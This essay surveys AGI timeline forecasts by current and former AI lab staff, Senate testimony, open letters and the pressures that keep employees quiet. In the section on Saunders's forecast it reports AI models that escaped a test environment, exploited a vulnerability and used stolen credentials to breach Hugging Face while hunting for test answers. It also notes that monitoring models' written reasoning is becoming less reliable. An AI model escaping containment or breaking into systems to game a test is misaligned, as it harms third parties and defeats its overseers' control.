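In November 2025, Sutskever gave a range of 5 to 20 years, or late 2030 to late 2045, for AI that can learn as well as a person and go on to surpass people. In the interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*, he began with the puzzle of why models do very well on hard tests but affect the economy much less than their scores suggest. A model might introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first when its user asks it to fix the second.

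He suspects that part of the cause is how companies use reinforcement learning. They are tempted to train on tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. The second will probably have the better career, but models are like an extreme version of the first.

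Sutskever thinks the more basic problem is that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes AI makes. Both Sutskever and Hinton accept that models need vast amounts of data, but Hinton is impressed by how much they can store, while Sutskever worries about how little they learn from each example.

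Sutskever expects improvements including wider use of value functions, which estimate how well an attempt is going before it ends. In simple reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and that one score must guide the training of every step. A value function can give feedback earlier, much as losing a piece tells a chess player at once that something went wrong. But Sutskever says that anything value functions achieve could be done without them, only more slowly, so they don't explain why people generalize so well.

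Sutskever described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, in which companies could count on more data and computing power to produce better models. Now that the supply of text is running out and computers are already very large, he thinks research matters most again. He doesn't believe that using 100 times more of everything would transform AI. If he is right, effective compute could grow exactly as Aschenbrenner predicted without producing AGI. His view also explains why his range is so wide, because nobody can predict when a discovery will happen by extending a trend.

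Sutskever has a stake in this view because his company is betting on new research. It has raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). He doesn't appear to have given a newer date. *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist* (Afifi-Sabet, September 2026) features his prediction that AI will one day do everything people can, but that prediction comes from a June 2025 speech, five months before the interview, and includes no date.

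### Karpathy's decade

When Karpathy spoke of a decade in October 2025, he was objecting to claims that 2025 would be the "year of agents". Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, names Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as one of those who made them. Karpathy used agents daily and found them impressive, but he didn't think anyone could yet employ one like an intern. He told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy*, that agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer properly, handled too few kinds of input and couldn't remember what people told them. He expected these problems to take about a decade to fix.

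Patel calculated that the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits for each token of its training text and about 320 kilobytes, some 35 million times as much, for each token of the current conversation. Karpathy compared what a model retains from training to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and what it holds from the conversation to working memory. A model starts its next conversation with the same weights as before, so it doesn't turn working memory into lasting knowledge as an employee does.

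When Patel asked why this should take ten years instead of one or fifty, Karpathy said he was relying on intuition. He had watched people make predictions about AI for about 15 years, and the problems seemed solvable but difficult to him. "If I just average it out," he said, "it just feels like a decade to me."

Some of that intuition came from his own false starts. At OpenAI he had worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages, which was far too early. An agent that clicks at random almost never succeeds, so it has nothing to learn from. Researchers first had to build language models, then train agents on top of them. He had also led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, where much work remained after a convincing demonstration. Reliability matters even more when a job has many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step job only 37%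 of the time, while at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time.

Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026 to build a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research, according to henry (2026), in *卡帕西删除Anthropic简介，入职68天疑似已离职*. In July he removed the company from his X profile, which started a rumour that he had resigned, but QbitAI reported that he denied it. When he joined, he said that the next few years would be especially important for language models, which doesn't contradict his forecast, because someone who expects AGI in 2035 can still have good reason to work on it now.

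### Why people with similar access reach different dates

The forecasts are easier to compare in calendar years. Tworek belongs with them, because he shares some of the same doubts about current models:

| Speaker | Milestone | Expected | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | AI overtakes human intelligence | 2028–2043 | Scale |
| Karpathy | AI agent that works like an employee | About 2035 | Several missing abilities, including lasting memory |
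| Sutskever | AI that learns as well as a person | 2030–2045 | Poor generalization |
| Tworek | AGI | By 2029 | No learning from failure |

Sutskever's and Karpathy's dates differ partly because they refer to different milestones. By training an AI in advance on almost everything a job requires, a company could perhaps build a useful AI employee that learns poorly. Sutskever's learner might come first and still need time to master each profession. His date could therefore be earlier or later than Karpathy's even if they agreed on every technical question.

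Karpathy, Sutskever and Tworek all worked at OpenAI, and all think current models learn badly from experience. Yet Tworek expects AGI by 2029, while Sutskever thinks his milestone could take until 2045. They mainly disagree about how long it will take somebody to invent a solution. People who work at a lab can't learn this from their work unless the lab already has a solution. Patel told Karpathy that he had no idea whether continual learning would take 5, 10 or 50 years. A year later, according to Mowshowitz, Patel expected superintelligence by 2030.

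The forecasters also differ in how much they expect AI to speed up its own development. If Karpathy was right in October 2025 that ten years of work remained at the pace of the time, almost nine years of it would be left in December 2026. METR estimates that AI makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. If all the remaining work sped up that much, it would be finished in early 2032. At five times the October 2025 pace, it would be finished in the autumn of 2028. Karpathy doesn't expect such a break with past trends, and told Patel that AGI would blend into the roughly 2% economic growth of the past two and a half centuries.

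Tadepalli also urges caution, arguing that Anthropic's models probably improved faster partly because the company had more computing power for experiments. If so, automated research contributed less to the improvement, and the later dates need less revision. However, in Todd's comparison, which covers the period of both interviews, AI experts generally predicted slower progress than occurred. Karpathy's new job should give him better evidence than Tadepalli's argument or Todd's comparison. If his team can use Claude to do a year's pretraining research in a few months, he will have a strong reason to shorten his ten-year forecast.

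## Senate testimony and open letters that appeal to inside knowledge

Hinton, Sutskever and Karpathy explained their predicted dates with ideas about how machines learn, which outsiders could assess. Other current and former staff have appealed more directly to what they saw at work, in testimony to the US Senate and in three open letters, mostly to support new laws or protections. Few of them have given a date.

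### William Saunders's three years

On 17 September 2024 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing subtitled "Insiders' Perspectives". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024), the official page for the hearing, lists only two of the four witnesses under a former job at an AI company: William Saunders (OpenAI) and Margaret Mitchell (Google). It lists Helen Toner under her post at Georgetown University, and David Evan Harris under jobs at a Californian policy group and at Berkeley. Harris had spent five years at Facebook and its parent company, Meta.

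Saunders was the only witness to give a forecast of his own. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) uses the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. His main evidence of rapid progress was that OpenAI's models had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming competition to winning a gold medal with o1. He had trained for that competition for years in high school, and told the senators that o1 had done better than he had "in an area relevant to my own job".

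OpenAI had reported that the model reached a gold-medal score when it could submit 10,000 answers to each problem, but under the contestants' limit of 50, it finished near the middle of the field. Contest problems are short, precisely stated and easy to mark, unlike most paid work. Saunders acknowledged that there were "significant gaps to close" before AGI, but he didn't name them or explain why three years might be enough.

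He worded the forecast carefully, calling AGI "plausible" in "as little as three years" without giving a probability for 2027 or a most likely date. Someone who expected AGI in 2040 but gave 2027 a small chance could have said the same thing under oath.

About two hours later, according to Hendrix's transcript, Senator Blumenthal closed the hearing by asking the witnesses to predict when AI would be as smart as people. Saunders replied that he had put the odds of "something that could be catastrophically dangerous" arriving in the next three years or so at 10% or more. He said many people inside OpenAI talked about similar things, but added that it would probably take longer, perhaps five or ten years.

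So Saunders considered three years the early end of his range, and his median for dangerous AI was later than September 2027. He may also have meant roughly 10% by "plausible", although the 10% was for a different milestone, since an AI system could be very dangerous but useless at most jobs. He spoke in the past tense and went straight on to why he had left OpenAI, so he may have been recalling what he believed when he resigned in February 2024. In that case, his three years end in early 2027.

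Saunders's three years, counted from the hearing, end in September 2027. As of December 2026, AI does not outperform people at most economically valuable work, so AGI as he defined it has not arrived. If it still hasn't arrived by next September, he won't have been wrong, because he claimed only that it might. More forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, now share his belief that 2027 is plausible.

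The 10% forecast is closer to coming true. Saunders had warned the senators about AI systems "autonomously conducting cyberattacks". In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment, found a previously unknown vulnerability that let them reach the internet, and used stolen credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

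The breach was not a catastrophe, but Saunders had forecast only something that *could* be catastrophically dangerous. Several outside safety experts thought the episode might have crossed the threshold for "critical" risk, the highest level in OpenAI's safety policy, though OpenAI had not confirmed this. Saunders never set a threshold of his own, so people could disagree about whether the breach fulfilled his forecast or whether that would take a much worse incident.

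### Helen Toner and the other two witnesses

Toner took her range of one to 20 years for AGI from people at the labs. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) called their attitude to AGI the biggest disconnect between insiders and the public. She wrote that people in policy circles treated AGI as "a science-fiction pipe dream or a marketing ploy", while engineers at seven companies, including Meta, Amazon and xAI, were working towards it in earnest.

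Toner had been a director of OpenAI but never an employee, and had left the board ten months earlier. Her testimony is better evidence of the range of views than of how many people held each one, because she cited no survey and her "many" and "some" could mean almost any proportion. The shortest estimate she passed on was one year from the hearing, which ended in September 2025 without AGI, and the longest runs to 2044.

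She did not vouch for the short estimates either. When Senator Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, she said it depended entirely on how fast the research went. She had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were right, but said they "may well be wrong". She also wrote that there was no agreed way to determine how quickly AI was approaching AGI, and no neutral way to settle experts' disagreements. The labs lack these too, which helps explain how people working on the same models could expect AGI in one year or in twenty.

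Confidentiality limited what she could add. Blumenthal asked her which events had taught her that a company's internal safeguards are fragile when money is at stake. She gave two examples and pointed out that both were already public. Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without waiting for approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. OpenAI had launched a voice assistant the day before a rival event at Google, and people inside OpenAI worried that the company had not fully kept its safety commitments. Her passing remark that people at several companies had told her something like "please help us slow down" was more revealing.

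Mitchell and Harris gave no dates. Mitchell, who by then worked at Hugging Face, said she didn't know what it would mean for AI to have human-level intelligence. She thought developers should say which tasks a system is for and build models for those tasks, because such models would be easier to test and control. Most of her testimony concerned the lack of research into how training data affects what a model does, and she compared the field to baking without recipes.

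Harris stressed that voluntary self-regulation had failed, and he spent much of his time on faked images, elections and child abuse. He told Blumenthal that the date of AGI might not matter much. At conferences held by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he had met hundreds of people trying to stop AI from wiping out humanity, and they wanted the same laws he did, including licences for developers and liability for harm. Blumenthal agreed and said he wouldn't believe anyone who told him not to worry for five or ten years.

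Haggstrom (2024), in *Some cheerful notes on the US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI*, places Toner and Saunders in AI safety, which is mainly concerned with future systems that might escape human control, and the other two witnesses, including Mitchell, in AI ethics, which deals more with harms from existing systems. He was pleased that the two camps got on so well. All four testified as insiders, but only Toner and Saunders spoke about dates, so whether the committee heard a timeline depended on which insiders it called.

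### *A Right to Warn*, June 2024

Saunders attached to his testimony the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024. Eleven of its 13 signers came from OpenAI and the other two from Google DeepMind. Eight were former employees and five were current ones. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. Hinton, Russell and Yoshua Bengio endorsed the letter.

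The signers wrote that AI companies have "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious the risks are. They said the companies have only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. They mentioned human extinction as a possible result of losing control of AI, but disclosed none of the information and made no forecast.

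The signatories asked companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies to support open criticism as long as it protects trade secrets, and not to punish people who go public with confidential information after other channels have failed. OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and said its staff already had an anonymous hotline.

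Two weeks after the letter's publication, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted it at the start of *SB 1047* (2024), its official analysis of an AI safety bill.

### The letter for SB 1047, September 2024

The next letter was about that bill, SB 1047. The bill would have made developers responsible for safety measures on models that cost at least $100 million to train, and it would have protected employees who reported dangers. By early September, both houses of California's legislature had passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom had yet to sign or veto it.

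The letter supporting California's AI bill appeared on 9 September. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 current and former employees among the signers, while Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported around 120. Tech.co also cited the San Francisco Standard's finding that 37 signers, about a third of the 113, worked for companies opposing the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The others included former staff, anonymous signers and people at companies that did not oppose the bill, such as Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah.

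The signers believed that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and wider access to biological weapons. They thought companies could reasonably test for these dangers and guard against them. OpenAI opposed the bill because it thought the measure would slow innovation. Anthropic's chief executive had written in August that parts of the amended bill still seemed concerning or ambiguous, but that other parts could do a good deal to prevent serious risks. An Anthropic employee therefore risked much less by signing than an OpenAI employee did.

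Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of the month. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he acknowledged that it had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI. He then convened a working group on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53 the following year, and it became law.

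### *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026

The third letter came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Stan (2026) reported 1,134 signers on the first day in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The letter's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), showed 1,171 about a day later, and Willison found 1,324 on 2 August. All signed as current employees of frontier AI companies, though some had changed employers. John Schulman, for example, co-founded OpenAI but signed as chief scientist of Thinking Machines.

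On the first day, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signers in *Pacing the Frontier* and counted 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. That means 24% withheld their names, compared with four out of five of the current employees who signed *A Right to Warn*.

The signers wrote that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They said it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but they saw a real risk that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

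This time the employers largely agreed. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work and that Anthropic was "glad to see broad agreement". Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied when the story ran. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said it expected that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", but did not suggest when.

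A company can endorse such a request without giving up anything to its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that industry leaders increasingly thought a slowdown might become necessary, but that no lab could risk being the only one to slow down. In September, Senator Scott Wiener and lawmakers from New York and Illinois asked the labs for more than the signers had. According to his office's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, they wanted an independently verified agreement to pace development until safety research catches up.

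### What a signature is evidence of

The three letters differ in who signed and what it cost them, but none contains a date:

| | *A Right to Warn* | Letter for SB 1047 | *Pacing the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | 13 | 113 to about 120 | 1,134, rising to 1,324 |
| Current staff | 5 | More than 37 | All |
| Anonymous | 6 | Some | 267 on the first day |
| Wording on timing | None | Severe risks "may soon" arise | Companies "could be close" to automating AI research |
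| Employers' position | OpenAI welcomed debate | OpenAI opposed the bill; Anthropic cautiously favoured it | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter |

People with very different timelines have supported the same letters. Hinton, whose range ran to 2043, and Kokotajlo, who chose 2027 for his scenario, both supported *A Right to Warn* and the letter for SB 1047. Their agreement that AI is dangerous and that employees need protection is not evidence of whose date is better. The letters also share signatories, so they do not represent entirely separate groups of witnesses. Saunders signed both 2024 letters, and Olah and Jan Leike, who once led Saunders's team at OpenAI and now works at Anthropic, signed the second and third.

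Companies certainly have unpublished information, but that alone is no reason to expect AGI sooner, because hidden results can be disappointing. Tworek moved his date later because of results at OpenAI that outsiders couldn't see at the time. Readers of *A Right to Warn* learned that insiders knew more than they did, but not whether that knowledge should make them more worried or less.

The claim in *Pacing the Frontier* is more informative because it has a direction. It is also about what companies believe, and several signers were in a position to know because they run the companies or direct their research. The claim is therefore strong evidence that the labs thought automated research might be near, but weaker evidence that they were right. "Close" could also mean six months or five years. Part of the basis for the claim was already public. In June, Anthropic had published research arguing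 that Claude was writing most of the code the company added to its own software, and that the world lacked the tools to pace this acceleration.

How much a signature reveals depends partly on what the signer could lose by signing. The 15 OpenAI employees who backed SB 1047 contradicted their employer on a bill it was trying to stop, so they presumably cared a good deal about AI's risks. An Anthropic employee who signed the July 2026 letter could add a name below the chief executive's. Signing had become much safer, so the later letter's having about a hundred times as many signers as *A Right to Warn* doesn't mean that concern inside the labs grew a hundredfold in two years.

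An earlier letter shows how the number of signatures can mislead. After OpenAI's board, including Toner, dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, about 700 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the directors resign. They had little information about the board's reasons. Many had shares whose value depended on the company staying intact, and all could see which side their colleagues were taking, so the signatures were hardly 700 independent judgements of whether the board was right.

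The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* also wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a comment that described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and called for coordination to slow it down, whereas Wildeford described signers who only want the option to do so. David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs a nonprofit, guessed that many had a general sense of unease with several causes. The wording had to be mild enough for all of them to sign, so it probably understates what the most worried signers think and may overstate the worries of others.

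The comments are more useful than the total. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, came closest to a forecast when he wrote that the labs were "very close" to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years testing what AI models can do, wrote that the recent pace had still been "a shock". Stephanie Chan, also at Google, said that AI's progress surprised her every few months, no matter how often she revised her predictions. These last two comments suggest that inside access had not enabled Rahtz and Chan to predict even the near future very well.

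Only 76 of the first 1,171 signers left a comment. The organisers could also have asked every signer for the year by which they thought automated research had a 50% chance of arriving. That could have produced the largest survey of lab employees' timelines so far, and the anonymous signers could have answered without risk.

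## Does leaving free people to speak?

Almost a quarter of those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day withheld their names, although Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed openly. The best reason to listen to people who have left is that staff who won't put their names to a request their bosses endorse are even less likely to voice opinions their bosses reject.

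Kokotajlo is the clearest example of someone who could say more after leaving. In *What 2026 looks like*, he promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, but OpenAI limited how far he could speculate in public, according to Astral Codex Ten, and the sequel didn't appear while he worked there. He quit in April 2024 and a year later published *AI 2027*, one of the most widely read AGI forecasts, which probably wouldn't exist if he had stayed. Hinton also felt he couldn't discuss the dangers of AI freely while Google was paying him.

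### What keeps employees quiet

A confidentiality agreement forbids staff to reveal unpublished company information, such as test results and training plans. They can still say that AGI is near, but the limits aren't always obvious. For example, a date can be confidential if it comes from the company's plans, as Aschenbrenner reportedly found with the document he shared.

Non-disparagement clauses forbid criticism, including criticism based entirely on public facts. Someone bound by one could probably say that AGI will arrive by 2027, but not that their former employer is unprepared for it.

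Money also keeps people quiet. Labs pay researchers partly in shares, which usually vest (become the employee's own) over several years. Those who resign or lose their jobs give up any unvested shares, as Coxon did at Anthropic. Vested shares can constrain former staff too, because they may have to wait for a private company to arrange a sale, and they lose money if the company's value falls.

Employees may also need approval before they publish. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying teams had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish.

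Loyalty is harder to measure, but Kokotajlo still had friends working on safety at OpenAI. He also warned of groupthink, because the majority's opinions and everyone's incentives determine which views seem reasonable inside a company. An employee who has absorbed the company's view has no other view to share on leaving, and may need months away from the office to form one.

People who leave an AI company no longer need its approval to speak or risk losing unvested shares for what they say, but they usually still have confidentiality obligations and friends at the company. Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI also faced a new restriction.

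### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox revealed the terms of the agreement that OpenAI gave departing employees. It banned them for life from criticizing the company or acknowledging that the ban existed, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2024). Those who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

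Companies often offer departing staff extra money in return for a promise not to criticize them. OpenAI instead threatened to take away pay that people had already earned. An employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called this "egregious and unusual". Because the agreement was secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee who said nothing had no complaints or had signed it.

Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He estimated that this was about 85% of his family's net worth. Publishing only a date for AGI would probably not have broken the agreement, but publishing a scenario in which a leading American lab builds an AI that kills everyone might have. His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere and valued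 his freedom to criticize OpenAI, but it is not evidence about whether AGI will arrive in 2027.

The day after the Vox story, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said he hadn't known and was embarrassed by it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his post.

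Vox then obtained documents that made this harder to believe. The blogger Hasnain quotes its finding that a termination letter signed by Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave people 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested units. Kwon acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019 and said his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Altman himself had signed incorporation documents from April 2023 that gave the company power over former employees' equity. His signature doesn't prove that he knew, because chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely.

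In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Fortune (2025) reported. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Sam Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices and his part in them. A current employee would probably not make that statement under their own name. Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor, which gave him more freedom to criticize OpenAI but also a possible motive to do so.

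Six days after the first story, OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed, and it released most of them from their non-disparagement terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity. The release didn't cover mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticize the employee, so some former staff may still be bound.

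In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, about other terms in OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. SEC rules forbid companies to obstruct people who want to report to the agency. OpenAI replied that its policies protected such reports and that it had already changed its exit process. The complaint was about access to regulators, so even if the SEC upheld it in full, former staff would still have no right to publish OpenAI's research results.

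### A conclusion without its evidence

In June 2024, soon after OpenAI relaxed its terms, Kokotajlo and other organizers of *A Right to Warn* spoke to the New York Times. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned readers not to expect jaw-dropping allegations. Kokotajlo said OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first, but his only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this but later acknowledged having run such a test. Platformer suggested that the charges seemed thin because confidentiality agreements prevented the signers from saying more. That is plausible, but the charges would seem just as thin if the signers had nothing more to say.

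A result from mid-2023 shows how much can stay secret under a confidentiality agreement. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls a project called RLSlow that convinced him OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models. Pachocki, now the company's chief scientist, spent that night at the office with a colleague, taking in the idea that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people and wondering how to alert everyone else. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, more than a year later.

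If someone who had seen the RLSlow results had resigned that autumn, they could have told a reporter that machines would overtake people within a few decades, but not why they had become so confident. To the reporter, they would have sounded like the many people who believed the same thing without having seen such results.

A former employee's prediction that AGI is coming soon tells a listener little about a lab's secret progress. As an example with invented numbers, suppose you think there is a 50% chance that the lab has made a secret breakthrough. Suppose also that 90% of the people who leave will predict AGI soon if it has, and 60% will if it hasn't, because they already believed it when they joined. Seeing the lab's results could almost settle whether there was a breakthrough, but one such prediction should raise your estimate only to 60%. Three would raise it to 77% if the speakers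 had reached their views independently, but former colleagues have usually spent years discussing the subject with each other.

A former employee can narrow this gap without breaking a contract. Aschenbrenner did so by describing where his information came from. Others could say whether unpublished results moved their AGI forecasts earlier or later, as Tworek did after leaving OpenAI, but few have.

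### Whistleblower laws and forecasts

Whistleblower laws protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing or danger. None of the main ones covers a forecast that AGI will arrive in a given year:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law itself |
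| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposal in the US Congress | Current and former employees, and contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger |
| EU whistleblower directive | Applies to the EU's AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, including former ones | Actual or likely breaches of the act |

SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if the danger they report involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, as Sayidali and colleagues point out. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill also narrowed the group of people it protects. A safety researcher probably qualifies, but a pretraining researcher, as Coxon was, may not, and the law doesn't mention people who have already left. It protects reports to the authorities or to certain people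 inside the company, not posts on X.

Most states protect only reports of lawbreaking. New York also protects reports of danger, and in September 2026 its officials began seeking complaints from staff at AI companies that may be breaking state law, according to Clark (2026) in *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out*.

The proposed federal act is broader. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who act in good faith, without requiring them to prove that anyone broke the law, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. But the Senate had not acted on it since sending it to committee in May 2025, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Its main sponsors therefore proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October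 the House had passed its version of that bill, but only the armed services committee had approved the Senate's version, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

The federal act would have helped Aschenbrenner with the memo in which he told OpenAI's board that the company's security was too weak. As the National Whistleblower Center explains, the act covers weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a company's technology. It would not have covered the document he shared with three outside researchers, because they weren't regulators or his superiors.

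The EU whistleblower directive sometimes protects people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But what they disclose must concern a breach of EU law, and the directive offers little protection to a researcher employed in San Francisco.

A prediction can qualify for protection if it is specific enough. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the breach of Hugging Face's systems and warned a government body beforehand. They write that it's unclear whether current law would have protected that employee at all. Under the proposed act, a warning that a named model could escape a particular test environment might well identify a substantial and specific danger. "AGI by 2027" wouldn't, because it doesn't identify the harm or what the company should have done about it.

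Even good protection can be hard to use. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company says it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that the staff who remain will draw their own conclusions. Even when a protected report succeeds, its evidence usually goes to an official, so the public may be no better able to judge the whistleblower's forecast.

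### Current staff who speak bluntly

Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI published *An Alien Mind* on its own website. In it Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He gave no date for AGI, but he strongly expected that progress could continue at its present speed until AI was improving itself. He thought the systems of the next few years would probably bring leaps at least as large as the recent ones. He also disclosed that one of OpenAI's main safety checks, reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, was becoming less reliable.

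Few former employees have said anything stronger. According to Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026), Altman called the essay important and reposted it. Hubinger was just as blunt two days later, when he said in a reply to Coxon that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer have to resign before saying in public that superintelligence may be near and that nobody is ready for it.

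Pachocki still left out much that readers would want to know. He based his expectation on "internal results" that he didn't describe, so readers could check it no better than if he had left. He also didn't mention OpenAI's latest training run, which had begun nine days earlier and was still secret, though it was highly relevant to an argument about how fast labs should scale.

In one respect, though, senior staff now have more freedom than people who have left, because they can get the company to release its own data. On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI reported that its agents did 3.1 days of work for every day its researchers worked. Constantin adds that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay. A former employee would have risked a lawsuit by publishing those figures.

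Leaving most affects what people say about their own employer. Pachocki criticized no particular company, and he defended OpenAI's work towards self-improving AI as the only way to stay at the frontier. Kokotajlo called OpenAI reckless, and Markov accused its chief executive of lying. Outsiders who want to know whether a lab keeps its safety promises should still seek out people who have left it.

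The difference also varies between companies and over time. In June 2024 no current OpenAI employee signed *A Right to Warn* by name, though one current Google DeepMind employee did. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that July that the company had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity but had put them in its standard severance agreements. He said Anthropic was removing the terms and wouldn't enforce existing ones against people who raised safety concerns. By September 2026 employees of both OpenAI and Anthropic were warning about superintelligence under their own names. One OpenAI employee said in response to Pachocki's essay that colleagues had felt this way all along and that the company's public communications hadn't shown it.

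Leaving may now do more to free people with long timelines to speak than people with short ones. A lab that raises billions of dollars to build AGI has little reason to mind if its chief scientist says that very powerful AI is close, but more reason to mind if a senior researcher says that its main method has disappointed him or that AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet. Tworek, Sutskever and Karpathy all made remarks of this kind after leaving OpenAI. None of them has said that the company stopped him from making them earlier, and they may have changed their minds. But if labs do discourage current staff from voicing such doubts, the public will hear too few of them and too many confident predictions that AGI is near.

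## Does leaving select for unusual views?

The nine best-known former staff are a tiny fraction of the people who have worked at frontier labs. Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). If just 1% of them thought AGI would arrive next year, that would be about 50 people, enough for one alarming resignation a week for most of a year. Outsiders would probably conclude, wrongly, that most of the staff agreed.

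The strongest case for discounting what former staff say is a possible selection effect, a distortion that arises when speakers aren't typical of the group they come from. It can occur even if no one lies or exaggerates. Four filters can cause it here: who joins a lab, who leaves it, who speaks after leaving, and whom the public hears.

### Joining, leaving, speaking and being heard

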